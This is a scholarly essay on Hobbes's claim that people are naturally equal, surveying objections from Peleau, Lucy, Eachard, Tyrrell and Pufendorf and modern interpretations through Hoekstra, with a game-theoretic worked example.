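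Several interpreters think this problem shaped Hobbes's later politics. Field (2014) argues that he changed his concept of political power between his earlier and later works because it was not enough to defend the power that subjects authorise a sovereign to use. Lloyd summarises Arash Abizadeh's argument that, for Hobbes, no sovereign could have enough force to keep order by force alone. On this reading, the state must present itself as a "mortal god" and frighten people with a power that is partly an illusion. If Abizadeh is right, even the sovereign of *Leviathan* is not irresistible in the sense Hobbes reserved for God. These arguments depend on rulers needing people to fight for them, and automated force could remove that need.

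### How the exemption bears on the four readings

These passages are the best evidence for the factual reading. In *De Cive* Hobbes says outright that people gave up the right to rule because they were equal in strength, and that someone who was not equal would have kept it. But his argument here requires only that no one is strong enough to hold out against all the others together. That would still be true if some people were ten times as strong as their neighbours.

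Supporters of the stipulation reading can point to Hobbes's wording in the *Elements*, where the remark about safety begins "it is supposed from the equality of strength". But in seventeenth-century English "supposed" could mean either assumed or believed, so the wording fits either reading. Even if Hobbes was assuming equality to describe a condition without natural rulers, he also said what a natural ruler would be like, and he thought that no human being fitted the description.

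On the acknowledgement reading, the passages show where the duty to acknowledge others as equals ends. Someone who could impose peace on everybody would not need to win their agreement by offering equal terms. Equality can therefore be a requirement of peace without binding a person whom no one can resist. Hobbes never says this explicitly about the ninth law, but it follows from his reason for the law.

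The recognition reading has the most trouble with irresistible power. If people owe one another acknowledgement because of their equal worth, the duty ought to bind someone no one can resist as much as anyone else, since weaker people have no other protection from him. A defender might reply that only God is above all law, as Hobbes told Bramhall, and that a man who could defeat everyone else would still be God's subject. The chapter *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature* lists equity, justice, mercy and humility among the divine laws that govern how people treat one another, so such a man would owe humility even to people who could do nothing to him. Hobbes doesn't draw that conclusion. When he imagines such a man in the same chapter, he says only that the man would have had no reason not to rule.

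## The first objections, 1656 to 1692

Hobbes's first critics took him to be stating a fact about strength and wits, and they answered him with counterexamples. They mostly started with people, and even insects, too weak to be anyone's equal, rather than with someone whose irresistible power would put them far above everyone else.

### People too weak to kill anyone

In August 1656 François Peleau, a young Frenchman who corresponded with Hobbes, sent him two objections to natural equality, both summarized in Hoekstra's chapter in the Lloyd volume. Peleau first argued that people could be equal in the state of nature only if they had equal shares of the faculties that make up human nature, and that they differ in strength, experience, reason and passion, which is Hobbes's own list of those faculties. His second objection was that the sick, the mad, the foolish, the small and the extremely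 timid cannot do to others what others can do to them, so Hobbes could not base equality on everyone's power to kill. Electronic Enlightenment's *Letter listing for 1650–1659* includes a separate set of objections by Peleau to *De Cive*, where Hobbes defines equals as people who can do equal things to each other.

The first objection refutes equality of ability but not Hobbes's definition, because one person can kill another without having equal faculties. The second challenges the definition. A man too ill to lift a knife cannot kill his healthy neighbour, although she can easily kill him. Plenty of other people could kill her, however, so she still has a reason to want peace with them. Mutual vulnerability therefore survives if it means that everyone is in danger from someone, but not if it means that everyone is in danger from everyone.

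The difference matters a good deal to the invalid, who is in the position Tom would be in if he could not harm Ruth. Hobbes's argument does not protect the invalid unless he might recover or has friends who would avenge him.

Mad people and timid people raise other problems. A madman may be more dangerous than most people because threats do not deter him, but nobody can rely on him to keep an agreement. A very timid man could kill but won't, which is a problem for equality of ability. He may also accept terms that a prouder man would refuse, which is a problem for the duty to acknowledge equality. Hobbes could fairly reply that few people are that timid, and that nobody can be sure a timid man will stay timid.

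Hobbes replied to Peleau, but the letter is lost. François du Verdus, another of his French correspondents, reported that Hobbes had dealt carefully with each point. In his answer, written in October, Peleau first disavows his errors, then corrects himself and says that Hobbes has instead cleared up all his doubts. He thanks Hobbes for his frankness and says he must now call him his teacher, because Hobbes has given him a private lesson.

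Peleau's change from "errors" to "doubts" suggests that Hobbes had explained what he meant but had not shown the counterexamples to be false. The remark about the public suggests that the explanation was not in his printed books. Perhaps Hobbes admitted that people are unequal and told Peleau why he called them equal anyway. But he may only have said that he was thinking of healthy adults. Peleau also had good reason to be polite to a famous philosopher. The exchange shows that Hobbes knew of the objection by 1656 and thought he could answer it, but not what his answer was.

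### Flies and castaways

William Lucy, a clergyman, attacked three chapters of *Leviathan* in *Observations, Censures and Confutations of Divers Errors* (1657), signing the preface as William Pike. He objected to Hobbes's claim that the weakest can kill the strongest by joining with others. In a passage Hoekstra quotes, he complained that by this reasoning Hobbes might bring in a fly, since "a Fly with company enough can effect any thing".

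This is a sound objection to equality of ability, since a person can have strong allies and still be weak. Lucy's joke discredits the word "equal" by making it sound silly when applied to a locust, but a swarm of locusts can still starve a village.

The objection does not affect the duty to acknowledge equality. Villagers have good reason to fear locusts, but treating them as equals would not save the crops. Insects cannot plan an attack, recruit allies, promise to stay away or refuse peace over an insult. Hobbes's weak man finds allies by using abilities that insects lack, and the same abilities allow him to accept or refuse terms.

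Fifteen years later John Eachard, another clergyman, made fun of Hobbes in *Mr Hobbs's State of Nature Considered* (1672), a dialogue between Timothy and a stand-in for Hobbes called Phylautus. Phylautus will not walk with a stranger in case the man gets behind him and bites his legs. The two imagine four men, Roger, Dick, Tumbler and Towser, arriving on an empty island with no obligations to anyone. Timothy explains that they are equal because Roger may have huge legs but Dick a quicker eye, and Tumbler a large fist and a strong grip but Towser better breath and longer nails.

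Eachard mocks the idea that people's advantages cancel out, and he is right that nothing guarantees it. If these four traits are unrelated and half of all people are above the midpoint in each, one person in sixteen will be above the midpoint in all four, and one in sixteen will be below it in all four. In practice both groups would probably be larger, because youth, health and good food tend to improve legs, grip and breath together.

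The joke does not refute Hobbes, however, if he reckoned together everything that affects a fight rather than each person's talents. Nor does it refute mutual vulnerability, since even if Roger had all four advantages, he would still have to sleep on an island with three other men.

Eachard's more serious argument concerns right. Phylautus says that each of the four has a right to the whole island. Timothy answers that four equal rights to the whole amount to a right to exactly a quarter each. If Roger demands half, he is unreasonable, even though there is no magistrate to tell him so. In the preface Eachard adds that people with equal rights to something they cannot divide can agree on its value or draw lots, and would fight over it only if they were "mad, or void of reason".

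The inference fails if a right is only a liberty, as it is for Hobbes. Four people may all be free to take the last place on a bench, but none owns a quarter of it, and whoever sits down first wrongs nobody. Yet in his laws of nature Hobbes recommends much the same sharing and drawing of lots as Eachard does. He would require Roger to hand over the others' quarters only when it is safe, whereas Eachard thinks Roger owes them as soon as he lands. So although Eachard laughs at equality of strength, he relies on a more demanding equality of right than Hobbes does.

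### The strong can find allies too

James Tyrrell, an English political writer, goes through the argument of *De Cive* step by step in *A Brief Disquisition of the Law of Nature* (1692). Like Peleau, he mentions people who cannot hurt anyone. He also compares Hobbes's equals to fighting cocks. If gamblers bet five to one on one bird and the other kills it with a lucky stroke, nobody will conclude that the two were equal by nature.

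Tyrrell is right about equality of ability, but even the favourite's risks add up over repeated fights. At Tyrrell's odds, the favourite wins five fights in six, which gives him slightly less than an even chance of winning four in a row.

Tyrrell returns to the fly to attack Hobbes's definition of equals. If beings are equal when they can do like things to each other, he says, almost any insect is a man's equal, since it may sometimes destroy him. He had read of a pope, identified by Hoekstra as Adrian IV, who choked on a fly in his drink. By Hobbes's definition, the fly and the pope would be equal by nature if the fly had done it on purpose. This is a good refutation of the definition, but it works less well against mutual vulnerability, because a fly that could choose whom to choke would be a formidable enemy, and a pope would have reason to make peace with it.

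Tyrrell's best objection is that although a weak man can find allies, a strong man can also combine with others as wise and strong as himself, and then the inequality will be greater than before. Cunning does not restore the balance either, because the stronger man may be just as cunning and just as lucky in taking his enemy by surprise.

This objection is stronger than the others. The repeated risks that threaten a lone strongman matter less to a group whose members guard one another. If Ruth had nine friends as strong as herself, they could take turns watching the well at night, and Tom's knife would be of little use. Ruth would still be vulnerable, but mainly to her friends, so she would have a strong reason to treat them as equals and only a weak reason to treat Tom as one.

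The citizens of ancient Sparta lived roughly this way. They called one another peers, and for centuries they held down a much larger population of serfs, the helots, whose revolts they feared. Such cases challenge both the claim that people are equal in ability and the duty to acknowledge equality. A ruling group has Hobbes's reason to acknowledge outsiders as equals only if the outsiders can harm the group for excluding them.

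Elsewhere in the book, Tyrrell says that no man has ever subdued all the others he met by his own strength, without their voluntary help. He thinks people gain power over others because followers defer to their valour, wisdom or kindness. This agrees with Hobbes's point that rulers depend on helpers, and it makes a lone master unlikely, but it does not rule out domination by a group like the Spartans.

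The agreement of these critics is some evidence that Hobbes meant natural equality as a fact, since they read him in his own century and thought it reasonable to answer him with examples of invalids and fighting cocks. The evidence is not strong, though, because Peleau and Tyrrell were attacking *De Cive*, where Hobbes states equality most flatly, and critics often choose the reading that is easiest to refute.

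Tyrrell also wants to keep natural equality. He grants that food, clothing and liberty are as necessary to other people as to oneself, so anyone who claims a right to them must allow others the same right. He says this kind of equality encourages friendship, not war.

### An equality of obligation

The German philosopher Samuel Pufendorf (1632–1694) had worked out an equality of right and obligation twenty years before Tyrrell's book. Saastamoinen (2019), in *Natural Equality and Natural Law in Locke's Two Treatises*, calls him the most widely read natural law theorist of the period. His main work appeared in Latin in 1672, and the 1703 English edition is titled *Of the Law of Nature and Nations*. Pufendorf names Hobbes repeatedly in its chapter headings, answers his reasons there for thinking that people are naturally at war, and calls the right of all men to all things "absurd".

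The second chapter of Pufendorf's Book III is titled "That all Men are to be accounted by Nature Equal". The word "accounted" recalls Hobbes's ninth law. Pufendorf also discusses topics that Hobbes had covered alongside that law, including pride, the division of goods and whether anyone is a slave by nature.

In Saastamoinen's reconstruction, Pufendorf argues that people cannot survive or develop their God-given abilities without social life, so natural law, which God imposes, requires them to keep up peaceful relations with one another. People vary greatly in how well they govern their own actions, but they all care intensely about their standing as human beings and cannot live peacefully with someone who claims to be a higher kind of human being. Everyone must therefore esteem and treat others as natural equals. The last steps are close to Hobbes's. Pufendorf mainly adds the divine command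 to be sociable, which applies whether or not people fear one another.

In *On recognizing men's natural equality*, a chapter of the shorter textbook he published in 1673, Pufendorf says that equality consists "not only" in the nearly equal strength of adults. He repeats Hobbes's point that a weak man can kill a stronger one by surprise, cunning or skill with weapons, but adds that each person must observe natural law towards others and may expect the same from them. In his view, having a better body or mind does not permit anyone to injure others, and people with few gifts or little luck have no less claim to the protection of the common law.

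Peleau's invalid is safe under this second kind of equality, at least in principle, because being harmless does not reduce what others owe him. Flies pose no problem for it either, since they have no obligations. Ruth and her nine friends would owe Tom the same treatment after forming their alliance as before. Pufendorf also disagrees with Hobbes about irresistible power. According to his headings, the power to impose obligations comes "Not from bare Strength", and not from excellence of nature alone.

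An essay in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* explains the difference through Pufendorf's idea of a moral entity, a status that people or God give to things by an act of will. A person's physical strength does not determine such a status, though others may consider it when they decide how to treat him. On this account, Pufendorf rejected what he took to be Hobbes's attempt to derive natural rights from human nature. Measurements of strength would then count against Hobbes's kind of equality but could not refute Pufendorf's.

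Pufendorf gets this advantage by assuming that God commands people to be sociable, a premise that Hobbes's argument from fear does not need. Without that command, Pufendorf's argument depends on the observation that people will not live peacefully with anyone who looks down on them. It then has the same gap as Hobbes's argument for the ninth law, since it gives a person who has nothing to fear or gain from others no reason to treat them as equals.

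Modern scholars disagree about whether Pufendorf's equality also expresses the worth of human beings. *Dignity and Equality in Pufendorf’s Natural Law Theory* (2019) describes dignity, in one of his senses of the word, as a moral status that obliges people to treat one another as equals. That would make him a forerunner of the recognition reading of Hobbes. Saastamoinen gives more weight to people's concern for their own standing and the trouble it causes. The textbook partly supports both views. Pufendorf writes that people feel a certain dignity in the very name of man, but he introduces the duty just after saying that no one would gladly associate with someone who does not value him as a fellow man.

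Whatever its basis, this equality leaves much inequality in place. Pufendorf thought it compatible with servitude and even slavery, and he held that people who refuse to behave as social beings can lose their basic moral standing and become the common enemies of all. According to Saastamoinen, the duty mainly requires people to accept that nature alone never makes one person the master of another, and that mastery always involves some element of consent. A master could therefore keep a slave without violating the duty, provided he did not claim that nature had made the man a slave.

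## Modern readings before 2013: a fact about power or an assumption the argument needs

Most twentieth-century readers took natural equality to be a fact, but few took it to mean equal strength. They read Hobbes as saying that no natural difference is large enough to give one person secure rule over the rest, a claim that the examples of invalids and lucky flies don't refute. In the 1970s, other readers began to doubt whether Hobbes's argument rests on a fact at all.

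### Differences that do not matter for politics

In *The Political Philosophy of Hobbes* (1936), the German-born philosopher Leo Strauss traced Hobbes's politics to a contrast between vanity, which makes people overrate themselves, and the fear of violent death, which corrects this. Marques (2009), in *Hobbes e a medida da desigualdade entre os homens*, reports that Strauss saw natural equality as the crucial difference between modern and classical political thought. Classical writers organised the government of a city around natural differences between people, but Hobbes thought such differences gave nobody a right to rule, so government needed another basis.

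Strauss's contrast helps explain why a fact about killing matters so much to Hobbes. A vain man who discovers that his neighbour could kill him learns that being wiser will not keep him alive, though he learns nothing about which of them is wiser. But Hobbes broke with the past less sharply than the contrast suggests, since natural equality was already a common doctrine when he wrote. His argument for it from people's power to kill was more unusual.

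*Equality in Hobbes with Reference to Aristotle* (1976) describes the disagreement more narrowly. Aristotle thought that some people cannot deliberate and are therefore natural slaves, with no part in government. Hobbes admits that people's powers vary, but treats the variations as unimportant for politics. The article also points out that Hobbes, in the introduction to *Leviathan*, says the passions, such as desire, fear and hope, are the same in everyone, although people desire and fear different things. This likeness does not involve strength or intelligence, and Hobbes relies on it when he expects both the strong and the weak to want peace.

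Marques takes Hobbes to mean that natural differences are unimportant for politics because people are equal in what they cannot do. Someone may be stronger or cleverer than everyone else, but nobody in the state of nature can impose their will on all the others by natural superiority alone. This is still a claim about power, and a single person who could dominate everyone else in this way would refute it.

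### Macpherson on equal insecurity and equal right

In *The Political Theory of Possessive Individualism* (1962), C. B. Macpherson, a political theorist at the University of Toronto, argued that Hobbes used equality to derive rights from facts. By "possessive individualism" he meant the view that people own themselves and their abilities and owe society nothing for them. He believed that Hobbes had modelled human beings on the competitors in a market society, even if Hobbes was not fully aware of it.

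Macpherson finds two factual equalities in Hobbes. People are equal in ability, because the weakest can kill the strongest, and equal in their hope of getting what they want, above all staying alive. Hobbes infers an equal right from each, without adding a moral premise. According to Macpherson, Hobbes thought he did not need one, because he saw no reason why anyone should have more rights than anyone else, and a person who wanted unequal rights would have to supply the reason.

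Macpherson compares Hobbes's assumption of equal rights to Galileo's assumption about motion. Earlier scientists had assumed that a moving object needs a force to keep it moving, while Galileo assumed that it keeps moving until something stops it. Earlier philosophers had derived rights from the purposes of nature or the will of God, and had usually concluded that rights were unequal. Hobbes regarded people as self-moving machines that all need to keep going, and assumed that they all had an equal right to do so unless somebody could show otherwise.

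Philosophers usually credit David Hume with the objection that no statement about what people ought to do follows from statements of fact alone. Macpherson accepts this for strict logical deduction but denies that all reasoning must meet that standard. He argues that people cannot live without some system of rights and duties, and that a system can bind everyone only if everyone is able to accept it. They can accept it only if they see themselves as equal in some respect that matters more than all their differences. Otherwise anyone could claim to be superior enough to be exempt from the rules. So people can derive duties from facts only if those facts include an important equality.

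This is a good argument that if people need common rules, and will accept only rules that treat them as equals, they have a reason to adopt such rules. But the "ought" then comes from their need for the rules, as in Hobbes's argument for the ninth law of nature, and not from their being equally easy to kill. The principle that nobody has greater rights unless someone can show a reason is also already a moral principle, and a believer in natural rank could reply that equality needs a reason too.

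Hobbes can avoid part of this difficulty because his natural right is only a liberty. But where no law or promise binds anyone, the weak and the strong both have that liberty, so equality of ability adds nothing to the inference.

Macpherson thought the factual premise failed for people who already live under a government, the people Hobbes was trying to persuade. In the state of nature everyone is completely insecure, and so equally insecure. A government gives everyone some protection, but not necessarily the same amount. In a market society, competitors threaten everybody's position, but people with enough property to hire others are much safer than people who have to sell their labour. Macpherson concluded that such unequal insecurity would not lead people to accept a common obligation. He pointed out that although they are all equally subject to the market, a rational person might reject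 the market as a whole.

He thought Hobbes had also overlooked the cohesion of the propertied class. Its members could maintain a government together, without a sovereign who has the power to perpetuate himself. Tyrrell had made a similar objection in 1692, when he said that the strong can find allies too.

The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin admired Macpherson's book but doubted its main thesis. In *Hobbes, Locke and Professor Macpherson* (1964), he argued that the conflict Hobbes describes does not require a market, because two people who live close together and want the same roots, or the same cave to sleep in, already have opposed interests. Berlin also thought Hobbes believed he was describing people in all times and places. He contrasted Macpherson's view with the traditional one, in which Hobbes starts from the fear of violent death and adds that nobody is too weak to kill a much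 more powerful man by joining with others. If the traditional view is right, people are vulnerable to one another under any economic system, although some systems may make the risks more equal than others.

In his closing chapter, Macpherson wrote that there was a "new equality of insecurity", and that twentieth-century technology had brought Hobbes together with the Levellers, the radicals of the English civil war. He was writing at the height of the Cold War, when a nuclear war could have killed the rich along with the poor. On this view, equality of insecurity is a fact that technology can create. Technology could presumably also destroy it, and an obligation that depended on it would then lose its basis.

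### No one strong enough to dominate

Other defenders of the factual reading used equality in a strategic argument about what people who wanted to survive would do if none of them could dominate the rest. Lloyd credits David Gauthier with pioneering this approach in *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969). Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton developed it in two books published in 1986, using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

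Gauthier and Kavka both emphasise that everyone can kill and be killed. In a 1983 article, Kavka takes Hobbes to mean that people's natural powers do not differ enough to make anyone an "obvious loser" in a conflict. This is a weaker claim than equal strength. Someone who would lose most fights may still risk one if he cannot tell beforehand that he will lose. M. M. Goldsmith, in *Hobbes's Science of Politics* (1966), had likewise stressed that without an agreed standard or judge, only a battle can settle a disputed claim to superiority.

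Marques gives equality of body and equality of mind separate roles in Hobbes's step from equality to anticipation. Because people are equal in body, surprise can decide a fight, so each concludes that striking first is his best protection. Because they are also equal in mind, each knows that the others have reached the same conclusion and know that he has too. Each therefore has an urgent reason to strike before the others do.

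Hobbes's argument would break down if people were very unequal. Gabriella Slomp, in a 1994 article on Hobbes and the equality of women, says that the state of nature would then be a state of peace under the rule of the most powerful. Hume and the twentieth-century legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart likewise treated rough equality of power as a condition under which people need rules of justice.

### A worked example

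Suppose that sole possession of the well is worth 10 to Ruth or to Tom, and that an equal share is worth 5. Each can hold back or strike. If they fight, the winner takes the well, and each loses 2 through wounds and lost work. Assume for now that they are equally strong. If both strike, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 5 minus 2, or 3. If only one strikes, surprise gives the attacker nine chances in ten of winning, so the attacker can expect 9 minus 2, or 7, and the victim 1 minus 2, or −1. The table gives Ruth's result first and then Tom's.

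| Equal strength | Tom holds back | Tom strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth holds back | 5, 5 | −1, 7 |
| Ruth strikes | 7, −1 | 3, 3 |

If Tom holds back, Ruth does better by striking, because 7 is more than 5. If Tom strikes, she still does better by striking, because 3 is more than −1. Tom is in the same position, so they both strike and get 3 each, although they could have had 5 by both holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A sovereign who imposed a penalty of 5 on anyone who struck would solve it, because each would then do better by holding back, whatever the other did. They would both gain 2 by submitting to such a sovereign.

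Now suppose that Ruth wins nine fights in ten, even when Tom surprises her.

| Ruth nearly always wins | Tom holds back | Tom strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth holds back | 5, 5 | 7, −1 |
| Ruth strikes | 7, −1 | 7, −1 |

Tom never gains by striking, so Ruth has no need to strike first out of fear. She may still strike out of greed, because a fight is worth 7 to her and an equal peace only 5. In Hobbes's terms, competition remains a cause of war, but diffidence does not. A sovereign who enforced equal shares would now leave Ruth worse off by 2, so she has no reason to agree to one.

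An agreement that gave Ruth 8 and Tom 2 would still leave both better off than fighting. When they were equally strong, either would have refused a share worth less than 3, but now Ruth will not let Tom have as much as 3. The bargain resembles the one Hobbes describes between a victor and a captive, in which both sides benefit but only one rules.

The example also shows how rough the equality can be. Suppose Ruth has a probability *p* of winning, the well is worth *V*, and she loses *c* by fighting, whether or not she wins. She can expect *pV* − *c* from fighting and *V*/2 from an equal peace, so she prefers peace if *p* is less than 1/2 + *c*/*V*. With the numbers above, the limit is 0.7, so she could win more than two fights in three and still prefer equal terms. If she lost 5 by fighting, she would prefer equal terms unless she was certain to win.

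The loser of a fight may also die, which the example has so far treated as no worse than going without water. Suppose that Ruth wins nine fights in ten but counts her own death as a loss of 30. She can then expect 9 − 3 − 2, or 4, from a fight, so she prefers an equal peace. Ruth and Tom are far from equal in ability, but Tom is still dangerous enough to give her a reason to treat him as an equal. The strategic argument therefore requires mutual vulnerability, and it requires equality of ability only when fighting does little harm.

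A different version of the example covers Hobbes's modest people, who would gladly leave their neighbours alone. Ruth and Tom are again equally strong, but they dislike unprovoked violence so much that attacking a peaceful neighbour is worth only 4 to each of them. Both will hold back if each is sure that the other will. But Ruth does better by striking if she thinks there is more than one chance in five that Tom will strike. Kavka distinguishes "dominators", who want to conquer, from "moderates", who do not. If more than a fifth of the people Ruth might meet are dominators, and she cannot tell which, she has a reason to attack every stranger. The moderates among them have the same reason to attack her, so the war does not depend on most people being aggressive.

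Hampton argued in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* that even once everyone prefers some sovereign to none, they may still disagree about who it should be, since many of them would like the job. Equality makes the disagreement worse because nobody is the obvious choice. If one person were far stronger than the rest, the others would easily agree to that person's rule, but that person could have forced it on them anyway.

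### Doubts about the factual argument

In "Thomas Hobbes's Counterfeit Equality" (1976), Gary Herbert called Hobbes's reasoning for natural equality "conspicuously unsound", but thought its practical purpose was to frighten citizens into seeing that they need a government. This would explain why Hobbes paid so little attention to obvious counterexamples. It would also be risky, since a reader who noticed the bad reasoning might stop being frightened.

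In "Acknowledgements of Equals" (1983), Joel Kidder approached the question through Hobbes's ninth law of nature. He argued that Hobbes's case for a social contract fails if some people are naturally superior, since they would gain nothing by giving up their natural right. The wording of the ninth law allows that such people may exist, so the law seems to undermine the argument that leads to it. Kidder's article and Nerney's *The Hobbesian argument for human equality* (1986) made equality a subject in its own right, and Hoekstra later listed both among the stimulating work on it.

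Marques started from Kidder's article in a talk given in May 2007 and published in 2009, four years before Hoekstra's chapter. Marques noticed that the ninth law looks circular. Hobbes uses natural equality as a premise in chapter 13, derives the laws of nature from the war that follows, and then seems to present the same equality as one of those laws. In the Latin *Leviathan*, the ninth law is simply that people are by nature equal to one another.

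Marques thinks the problem remains even if chapter 13 is about the fact of equality and the ninth law is about acknowledging it, because people in chapter 13 go to war only if they already believe they are equal. But a weaker belief is enough to lead them to war. Ruth will fear Tom if she believes he can kill her in her sleep, even if she also believes he is a fool and far beneath her. The ninth law can then forbid her to treat him as an inferior without repeating anything she already accepts.

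Marques solves the problem differently. He reads chapter 13 as describing people without a government and the ninth law as describing people who have one. In his view, Hobbes agreed with Aristotle that people differ by nature in their ability to plan and foresee. Without a government, this difference has little effect, because nobody can carry out a long plan when strangers may seize the results, and constant fear forces everyone to become as prudent as they can. Once a government protects people's property, those who plan well can build up advantages and pass them on to their children.

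Suppose the best planner in the state of nature lives at a level of 3 and the worst at a level of 2. A government might raise the first to 30 and the second to 5. Both would be better off, but the gap between them would grow from 1 to 25. Marques thinks the ninth law requires the person at 30 to remember how much of this he owes to the peace, which the person at 5 also helped to make. In return, he must profess publicly and convincingly that all people are equal by nature. This is a small burden, because he would lose the most if the state collapsed.

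Marques uses the same comparison to explain Hobbes's hostility to Aristotle's defence of slavery. Slaves may live at a level below 2, and so would be better off with no government. They then have strong reason to rebel, and their masters have to spend heavily on suppressing them, as the Spartans did with the helots.

This account explains why Hobbes would want people to act as equals when they are not. But the person at 30 has a reason to conceal his superiority only if people with less could bring down the state, so the account still depends on a fact about power. Marques accepts this. He says that beings so clearly superior that others could not threaten them would have no need to seek peace. They could exploit the rest as humans exploit animals without breaking any law of nature.

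Marques's evidence that Hobbes privately agreed with Aristotle is weaker. Hobbes ridicules Aristotle for thinking that philosophers should rule, although Aristotle's natural master has practical foresight, which a philosopher may lack. Marques suggests that Hobbes made this mistake on purpose, as a hint to careful readers, and compares it to the hidden messages Strauss claimed to find in other philosophers. But Hobbes may simply have been unfair to an opponent he disliked. He had also already discussed practical foresight in chapter 13, where he argued that equal time gives people equal prudence. Marques adds that the ninth law forbids anyone from openly stating the reason behind it. If so, Hobbes came close to breaking his own law by printing "if Nature have made men unequal".

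### Equality as a stipulation

S. A. Lloyd defended the stipulation reading in *Morality in the Philosophy of Thomas Hobbes* (2009), arguing that Hobbes must posit equality to describe a condition without natural rulers. Anyone who could master all the others would be a common power, and the case would no longer be the one Hobbes was asking about, so he has to exclude such a person from the start.

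Economists do something similar when they study perfect competition. They assume that no company is large enough to set the price of what it sells, and then work out what will happen. A monopoly is a market that the model does not describe, so pointing to one does not refute them. In the same way, an island with an unbeatable giant would not show that Hobbes was wrong about the state of nature, because the islanders would not be in one.

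Macpherson and Berlin give this approach some support, although neither held the stipulation reading. They disagreed about where Hobbes found his picture of human nature, but agreed that he had built a model rather than reported how any particular people had lived. Gordon Hull went further in *Hobbes and the Making of Modern Political Thought* (2009), claiming that Hobbes never says people are equal in the state of nature, only that political philosophy would be better if it assumed they were equal. The English *Leviathan* contradicts him, since Hobbes refers in chapter 14 to the condition of mere nature "where all men are equal".

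The stipulation can be much weaker than equality of ability. Hobbes only has to exclude any person or united group with the power to rule everyone else. He can allow Peleau's invalids, since their weakness does not make anyone else a ruler. He must exclude Tyrrell's alliance of strong men if it is strong enough to govern its neighbours, because it would then be a common power over them.

If equality is an assumption that merely defines the case, Hobbes did not need to prove it. Yet he argues from secret plots, alliances and experience that people really are nearly equal. A supporter of the stipulation reading can answer that he wanted to show that the case is worth studying. Hobbes wanted to warn his readers what would happen to them if their government fell, and the warning applies to them only if no natural ruler would quickly take over, which is a question of fact. So the stipulation protects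 his reasoning about the state of nature from counterexamples, but it does not guarantee that real people without a government would be in that state.

A stipulation also differs from a moral norm, because it defines the case under study without telling people how to behave, as the ninth law does. A chess problem may give both sides the same pieces, but that doesn't oblige a player in a real game to give back a captured queen. Similarly, a follower of Aristotle could grant equality for the sake of argument, agree with everything Hobbes infers from it in chapter 13, and still treat his servants as natural inferiors. Hobbes would call him proud, but to show that he ought to behave differently, Hobbes needs a reason that applies to people as they are, including any who really are unequal.

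## Hoekstra's case in 2013 that Hobbes thought people unequal

On the stipulation reading, Hobbes needs a reason why people who are unequal should behave as equals. In his chapter in the Lloyd volume, Hoekstra argues that Hobbes thought people in general were unequal in each of the natural powers he named. Hoekstra then examines the arguments by which Hobbes might still have reached equality and concludes that they don't establish it.

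### Unequal in all four powers

Hobbes says in *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic* that human nature consists of four powers: strength of body, experience, reason and passion. Peleau complained in 1656 that people differ in all four, and Hoekstra remarks that Peleau could have quoted Hobbes's own books to prove it.

On strength, Hobbes says that to honour a man is to recognise that he has "the odds or excess of power" over a rival. He defines a person's power as the amount by which it exceeds someone else's, because one man's power resists another's and equal powers cancel out. In a world of perfect equals, no one would have power in this sense. In *Leviathan* he defines natural power as the "eminence" of some faculty, such as extraordinary strength. Neither definition shows how large the differences between people are, but both would be odd definitions for someone who thought the differences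 negligible.

Hobbes says that old men are more prudent than young men, other things being equal, because they remember more. He adds that people with quick imaginations are more prudent than slow people, because they observe more in the same time. That remark is awkward for his later argument that equal time gives equal prudence, since two people of the same age may learn at different speeds. Hoekstra also cites Hobbes's friend John Aubrey, who reported that Hobbes used to say he would rather take medicine from an old woman who had sat at many sickbeds than from the most learned physician without experience.

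The evidence on reason is more mixed. Hobbes devotes a chapter of the *Elements* to the "odds, and excess of capacity" that we see daily in one man above another. He thinks people are dull because they care mostly about bodily pleasure, which he guesses comes from sluggish spirits around the heart. But in the same chapter he argues that people's brains are much alike, since the senses work as well in foolish people as in wise ones. He says that people would be "almost equally" disposed to accept sound reasoning if their minds were blank paper, but they resist it because they have already filled the paper with false opinions. So some of the inequality comes from what people have learned, which makes it weaker evidence of natural inequality. Hoekstra can answer with the later *De Homine* (1658), where Hobbes says that foolishness is the fault of nature only.

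People differ most in their passions. Hobbes says that hardly any two men agree on what to call good or evil, and he contrasts the vain with the moderate. He defines courage as contempt of wounds and death, and a man with plenty of it will fight differently from a timid one. In *Leviathan* he says that some people are so harsh and stubborn that society must keep them out or expel them. This is consistent with his remark that the passions are the same in everyone, because everyone can feel fear, but to different degrees.

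A defender of the factual reading could accept all these passages, because Hobbes said only that people's differences were too small to support exclusive claims, not that people were identical. Hoekstra therefore needs to show that the differences affect who survives. He argues that strength, wits and temper all influence a person's chances of winning or avoiding a fight, and that some kinds of people will do better than others on average. Hobbes thought adults stronger than children, men more likely to subdue women than the reverse, and the old more prudent than the young.

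### Balance, contentment and hope

An old man has more prudence than a young man but less strength, so perhaps people are roughly equal because their advantages and disadvantages balance when, as Hobbes puts it, "all is reckoned together". Hoekstra objects, much as Eachard had, that a person with one advantage may well have a second. He adds that a person's weakness may be too small to offset the advantage. For example, a very strong man with slightly poor hearing is still a dangerous enemy.

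Hobbes also denied that talents exclude one another. The Spanish physician Juan Huarte had written a famous book on the varieties of human wit, in which he often treated certain faculties as contraries that one person could not combine. According to Hoekstra, Hobbes attacks this view in the closing pages of *Leviathan*, without naming Huarte, and argues that one man can have many excellences. His example is his dead friend Sidney Godolphin, who had clear judgement, a rich imagination, eloquence and courage. Godolphin was far abler than most people, yet he died by what Hobbes calls "an undiscerned and an undiscerning hand", killed by someone who may not even have known who he was.

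Hobbes claims that people are even more equal in mind than in strength, and he takes everyone's contentment with his own share of wisdom as a sign of this. Hoekstra points out that Hobbes's phrase "a greater equality" contradicts his own view, stated elsewhere, that inequality has degrees but equality does not. The inference from contentment to equality also fails. Many people think themselves unusually good-looking, but it doesn't follow that they are content with their looks, let alone that they are all equally good-looking. Even the joke in the passage counts against equality, because a reader who laughs at other people's conceit usually feels a little wiser than they are.

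The Italian scholar Giuseppe Sorgi concluded that Hobbes was offering outright sophisms here. Hoekstra replies that such criticism should make readers ask whether they have misunderstood what Hobbes was trying to do. That is a fair question, but a weak argument doesn't prove that its author had another purpose. Hobbes may simply have thought the argument was better than it was, or kept it because he liked the joke.

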